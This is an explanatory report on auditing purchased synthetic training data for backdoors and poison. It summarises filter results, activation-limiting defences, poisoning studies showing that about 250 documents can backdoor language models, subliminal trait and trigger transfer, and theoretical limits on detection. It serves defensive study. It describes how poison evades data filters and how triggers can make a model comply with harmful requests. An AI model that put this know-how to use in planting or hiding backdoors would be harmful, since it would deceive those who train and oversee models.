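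SCR uses a clean reference, so it doesn't need most of the examples to be clean. In some of its CIFAR-100 tests, 5% of the dataset was poisoned, which added about 2,500 mislabelled pictures to a class with only 500 of its own. SCR still found more than 99% of them. GradSentry also worked when more than half of the data was poisoned, because it scores each text separately. Two older filters that compare examples with one another did much worse at those levels.

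### When every example is synthetic

Researchers have tested these filters mainly on real photographs, digits and texts that they had poisoned. No one appears to have published a test of activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCR or GradSentry on the synthetic datasets from the federated experiments.

Clean synthetic examples may also have unusual statistics. A generator may draw the wrong object, repeat the same composition, or produce pictures in two distinct styles because the prompts were worded differently. A filter could mistake any of these for poison. A loss-based filter might also remove very typical pictures because they are easy to learn.

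A reviewer of the spectral signatures paper raised a similar objection. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), the reviewer remained concerned that the researchers had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the method.

There is some evidence that natural differences within a class need not prevent detection. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and their clustering still separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and still removed all the poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences within a class show up less in a network's activations because the network doesn't have to learn them. This might also apply to differences in style between synthetic pictures, but nobody has established that.

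Clean reference pictures may not solve the problem if they are real photographs and the delivered pictures are synthetic, because all the synthetic pictures could differ from the references in similar ways. SCR compares each class with the others, so a shift common to all classes might not raise an alarm. If SCR did flag a class, it might remove many clean synthetic pictures, because its threshold would come from real photographs. Yang and colleagues drew their references from the same kind of data as the pictures they inspected.

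The most direct evidence on model-generated data is discouraging. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, and they recommend also examining the trained model.

### Limiting the activations during training

Bi and Li instead use the synthetic data without deciding whether any of it is poisoned. Earlier research had found that triggered inputs often produce unusually large activations in a backdoored network. Bi and Li therefore set an upper limit on each activation in four layers of the image classifier and reduce any larger activation to its limit.

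The limits must be low enough to block the backdoor but high enough to leave ordinary classification intact. A server with clean data could lower them until accuracy began to suffer. Bi and Li have only the synthetic data, whose labels may be false, so they compare the network with itself. After each merge of the clients' models, the server chooses the limits that minimise

sum over the synthetic examples of (outputs with limits − outputs without limits)² + λ × (size of the limits).

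The first part keeps the network's behaviour on the synthetic examples roughly the same, whatever their labels. The second part pushes the limits down, and λ determines how strongly. The server raises λ by a tenth if the limits have reduced accuracy on the synthetic data by less than a set amount, and otherwise reduces it. Five or fewer repetitions per round are enough, and the network's own weights do not change.

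The synthetic data may contain triggered pictures, for which the first part also favours keeping the backdoor's outputs. The method therefore depends on the second part cutting off the backdoor before it does much harm to ordinary classification. This mostly worked in the experiments. The table shows attack success without and with the limits. "Few" means that all clients take part in every round, and "many" means that the server selects some of them each round.

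| Dataset, clients and spread of classes | Attack success, same architecture | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success, mixed architectures | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, few, even | 92.7% → 4.7% | 3.1 | 93.4% → 6.0% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, few, uneven | 90.4% → 19.2% | 0.2 | 91.6% → 20.2% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, many, even | 96.3% → 11.8% | 4.1 | 96.4% → 16.6% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, many, uneven | 92.9% → 19.7% | 1.8 | 92.2% → 23.1% | 1.4 |
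| CIFAR-100, few, even | 89.0% → 8.3% | 4.7 | 89.3% → 9.9% | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, few, uneven | 81.6% → 2.5% | 4.6 | 84.2% → 3.4% | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, many, even | 91.0% → 14.0% | 2.7 | 90.9% → 14.2% | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, many, uneven | 89.2% → 8.9% | 2.5 | 89.0% → 9.7% | 1.5 |

None of the seven older defences came close to these results. Some of the remaining success rate is ordinary error. With few clients and unevenly spread CIFAR-10 classes, the rate was 11% without any attack, compared with 19% here. In some settings, the loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks. On CIFAR-100 with few clients and evenly spread classes, accuracy started at only 37.9%, so a loss of 4.7 points is about an eighth of it.

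The limits work less well against the classic client-side attack. Bi and Li compromised two of ten clients on CIFAR-10 and tried three kinds of trigger. The limits reduced attack success from 60–97% to 22–41%, and accuracy fell by up to 6.8 points. Without an attack, the limits lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so a server could use them as a precaution.

Bi and Li tested the defence against poisoned synthetic data with only one kind of trigger, and only on images. The defence relies on triggered inputs producing large activations, which might not happen with a different backdoor. They also did not test whether filtering the synthetic images before training would have worked just as well.

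The defence suppresses a backdoor but doesn't remove it from the weights. During training, the server sends clients the merged model without the limits, so that malicious clients can't adapt to them, and adds the limits only at the end. Until then, the clients' models can still contain a working backdoor. Anyone who later removed the limits could restore the backdoor. The defence also doesn't show whether any examples were poisoned, or which ones, so the server's operator could keep buying data from the same source.

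## What a passed check proves

An inspector may run several of these checks on a delivery and find nothing. Whether that is reassuring depends on how likely the checks were to detect any tampering, and on how likely tampering was beforehand.

### Coverage is not the chance of being clean

On average, MERO's vectors fired 93% of the sampled four-node triggers and exposed 83% of the trojans. This doesn't mean that a chip which passes has a 93% or 83% chance of being clean. Both figures describe only chips that do contain a trojan. The chance that a chip still contains one after passing also depends on how common trojans are:

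chance of a trojan after a pass = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of a trojan before the test and d is the trojan coverage, and the formula assumes that clean chips always pass. With d at 0.83, a pass lowers the chance of a trojan to 0.17% if one design in a hundred contains one, and to 14.5% if half do. The inspector has to get p from a source other than the test.

The value of d is also less reliable than it looks. Chakraborty and colleagues built their random trojans from conditions that each occur in at most 20% of vectors, and assumed that conventional tests would find trojans built from more common conditions. A real attacker doesn't choose at random, and d is zero against one who knows the test set and picks a trojan it misses.

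Some of the samples were probably small, too. All six four-node percentages for the circuit s13207 are whole eighteenths, which suggests only 18 trojans (or a small multiple of 18) remained after Chakraborty and colleagues discarded the impossible ones. If there were 18, MERO's trojan coverage of 88.89% means it detected 16 of them, and the true share could plausibly lie between 65% and 99%. The figures for s15850, which accounts for most of MERO's lead over random vectors on four-node triggers, fit a sample of 79.

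### What data checks report instead

In hardware-trojan detection, a coverage figure refers to a defined population, such as all triggers made of four nodes below a given rarity, from which anyone can draw a new sample. No dataset filter's detection rate appears to refer to such a population, so it applies only to the attacks the filter's developers tried. SCR's 99.7% on CIFAR-10, for example, is an average over twelve published attacks. TrojAI's secret collections came closer to a defined population, but they consisted of trained models, not datasets.

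Reading a random sample lets an inspector put an upper limit on the share of poisoned examples. If the inspector reads n random examples, would recognise any poisoned one, and finds none, the poisoned share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean examples the limit is about 1%, so a delivery of 10,000 could still contain about 100 poisoned examples.

### How many alarms are false

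A check can also mislead by raising too many false alarms. For example, the input screening that Liu and colleagues described in 2017 caught 99.8% of triggers but also flagged 12.2% of legitimate inputs. It used one decision tree, a classifier made of simple rules, for each of the ten digits, and treated an image as an anomaly if no tree accepted it as its digit.

These rates come from screening the inputs to a finished network, and a filter for training data would have different ones. But suppose that a filter had the same rates, and an inspector applied it to 10,000 synthetic examples:

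| Poisoned examples | Flagged examples | Poisoned share of those flagged | Poisoned examples missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,220 | 0% | – |
| 100 | 1,308 | 7.6% | 0.2 |
| 1,800 | 2,797 | 64% | 3.6 |

The last row has as many poisoned examples as the main federated attack on CIFAR-10.

Such a filter could clean the data, but it would also remove about an eighth of the good examples. It would be much less useful for deciding whether the supplier delivered any poison, because 100 poisoned examples raise the number of alarms only from 1,220 to 1,308. A clean delivery would produce about as many alarms if its false-alarm rate were 13.1% instead of 12.2%. Without a golden reference, the inspector can't measure the rate on this supplier's clean data precisely enough to tell those two rates apart.

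With 100 poisoned examples in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% before half of the flagged examples were poisoned. Logic testing against known correct outputs doesn't have this problem.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the data it needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more.

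Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly scaling the amount of training text in proportion to model size. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

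The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught an eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A small spot check will therefore probably miss all the poisoned documents. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250, an inspector must read about 1.2% of the collection, however large it is. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is roughly three billion tokens (words or parts of words).

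All of these backdoors had triggers, and most produced simple behaviour. A backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. They didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

It is also unclear whether the result extends to the small classifiers in the federated experiments. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and their results can't separate the effects of the two.

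Later studies differ on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training set. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), two models poisoned with 100 examples revealed about 6% to 7.5% of their training data nearly word for word, whether the fine-tuning set had 2,500 examples or 10,000. Draganov and colleagues, however, found that their attack depended on the share. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An inspector therefore can't set one safe limit for all attacks, either as a number or as a percentage.

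### Traits in data that looks unrelated

Reading every example might not be enough either. In subliminal learning, one language model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through data with no visible connection to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A teacher model is told to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often. There is no trigger, so anyone who thought to ask the student about animals could notice the change, but someone reading the lists would find no sign of it.

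Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. It depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small add-on commonly trained in place of the model's own weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Test conditions also mattered. One student named wolves 50% of the time when the test began with the same standing instruction as its training, but only 13% of the time with no such instruction. The rate before training was 9%.

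Triggers can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name. The student models were then trained on number lists that contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none of the other prompts.

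In that experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, but a buyer of synthetic data normally receives only the text. With text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, and the rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. They present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

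The original effect also required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer a skill at counting letters to a model from another family, the student did no better than one trained on an ordinary teacher's output. Draganov and colleagues did transfer traits between model families. None of the main filters they tried flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones.

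All of this evidence comes from language models. The image classifiers in the federated experiments don't share starting weights with the generator, and nobody appears to have shown subliminal transfer in such a setting.

An auditor may still be able to find a trait of this kind without knowing what to look for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have one teacher generate datasets for several different tasks. They then train a copy of the same base model on each dataset and record how the weights change. The copies learn different skills, but a trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance.

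Suppose three datasets move a model's weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 in another. Dividing the average by the variance gives 150 for the first direction and about 0.5 for the second, so the method picks the small but steady change. The auditor then exaggerates that change in the model and checks how its answers change. In tests with animal preferences, the exaggerated model brought up the animal in reply to unrelated questions.

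According to Egan and colleagues, if exaggerating the change has no effect, the teacher passed on no trait that meets their assumptions: the trait appears consistently in every dataset, the tasks don't require it, and the datasets vary enough. This is the closest the work on data comes to a coverage statement, because it specifies what the check would have found. They didn't test traits with triggers, which might stay hidden even in the exaggerated model if nobody supplies the trigger.

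In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) biased a teacher model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. The changes that the teacher's data would make to a student's weights were correlated with that pattern. They suggest using this correlation to audit data, but they found it in teachers biased in this particular way.

### Poison that needs clean data to work

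An inspector who trains a test model on the delivered data and examines it can still miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list included the same user name. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists with other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the original name, and never otherwise. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

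Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell at first whether the German goes with the task or with the name, because every poisoned example contains both. Clean examples of the same task without the name settle the question. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m)),

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name, and a is much smaller than c. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength for 5,000 poisoned examples is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 0.03.

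Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small image classifier. They poisoned its training data with 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The patch made the classifier call digits outside that range 7 in 9.8% of cases, which rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4. But even without the clean data, the patch nearly always worked on digits from 0 to 4, so testing it on those digits would have revealed the backdoor.

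The effect might also occur in federated learning, where the clients hold clean data of the same kind as the delivery. But the clients train on their data after the server has trained on the synthetic data, not on a mixture of the two, and nobody appears to have tested whether the effect occurs in that case. Until someone does, it is safer to examine the model again after the clients have trained it.

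### What the theory rules out

The failures so far might only mean that the checks need improvement. Some theoretical results do describe backdoors that no practical check could find, but most require an attacker with more control than a data supplier has.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. One of the paper's constructions uses digital signatures, the technique that proves who sent a message, to add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can only query the backdoored model has no practical way to find even one input on which its output differs from the original model's.

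The other backdoor construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The company trains honestly on clean data, but replaces the random numbers that start the training with chosen ones. Telling the chosen numbers from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers only certain simple kinds of network.

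A supplier of synthetic data can't use either method if the server does its own training and draws its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggested, but didn't prove, that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this strict sense, because of the spectral method of Tran and colleagues. Some later poisoned data has survived the spectral method, but surviving a list of filters doesn't make a backdoor undetectable in principle.

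Christiano and colleagues (2024) asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They proved that a defender can do so for any kind of function that a computer can learn efficiently, provided that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Their negative result concerns an attacker who chooses the model's function directly. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons data never does this.

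Kaneko's own argument concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker labels the examples using a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. Training then produces a model that follows the rule, so the training procedure can learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of the others, the defender's copy is wrong at most 5% of the time. A rule that is too hard to learn in this way, such as one protected by cryptography, is also too hard to plant.

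Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and stayed at chance when it was hard.

The result is of limited help to an inspector, because Kaneko's defender already knows which examples are triggered. A poisoned delivery contains all the examples the attacker used, but the inspector isn't told which ones they are. The argument is also about false labels, so it doesn't clearly cover correctly labelled poisoned examples like those of Lu and colleagues.

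Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) showed that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. This limit does apply to a purchased dataset. Suppose every picture with a certain watermark has the label "ship". An attacker may have added the watermark, or the pictures may come from a photographer who specialises in ships. The dataset would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of it alone could tell them apart. Khaddaj and colleagues based their own detection method on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

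| Result | What the attacker must control | Does a supplier of data control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues: backdoors that no practical test can find | The finished model, or the random numbers used in training | No, if the server does the training |
| Christiano and colleagues: backdoors whose triggers no practical defence can recognise | The function the model computes | No |
| Kaneko: a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule | Only the labels | Yes, but the inspector lacks labelled triggers |
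| Khaddaj and colleagues: no detection without assumptions | Only the training data | Yes |

The generating model differs from the dataset because its supplier controlled the training. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues concern classifiers, not generators, but they give a buyer little reason to trust a clean result from querying a supplier's model.
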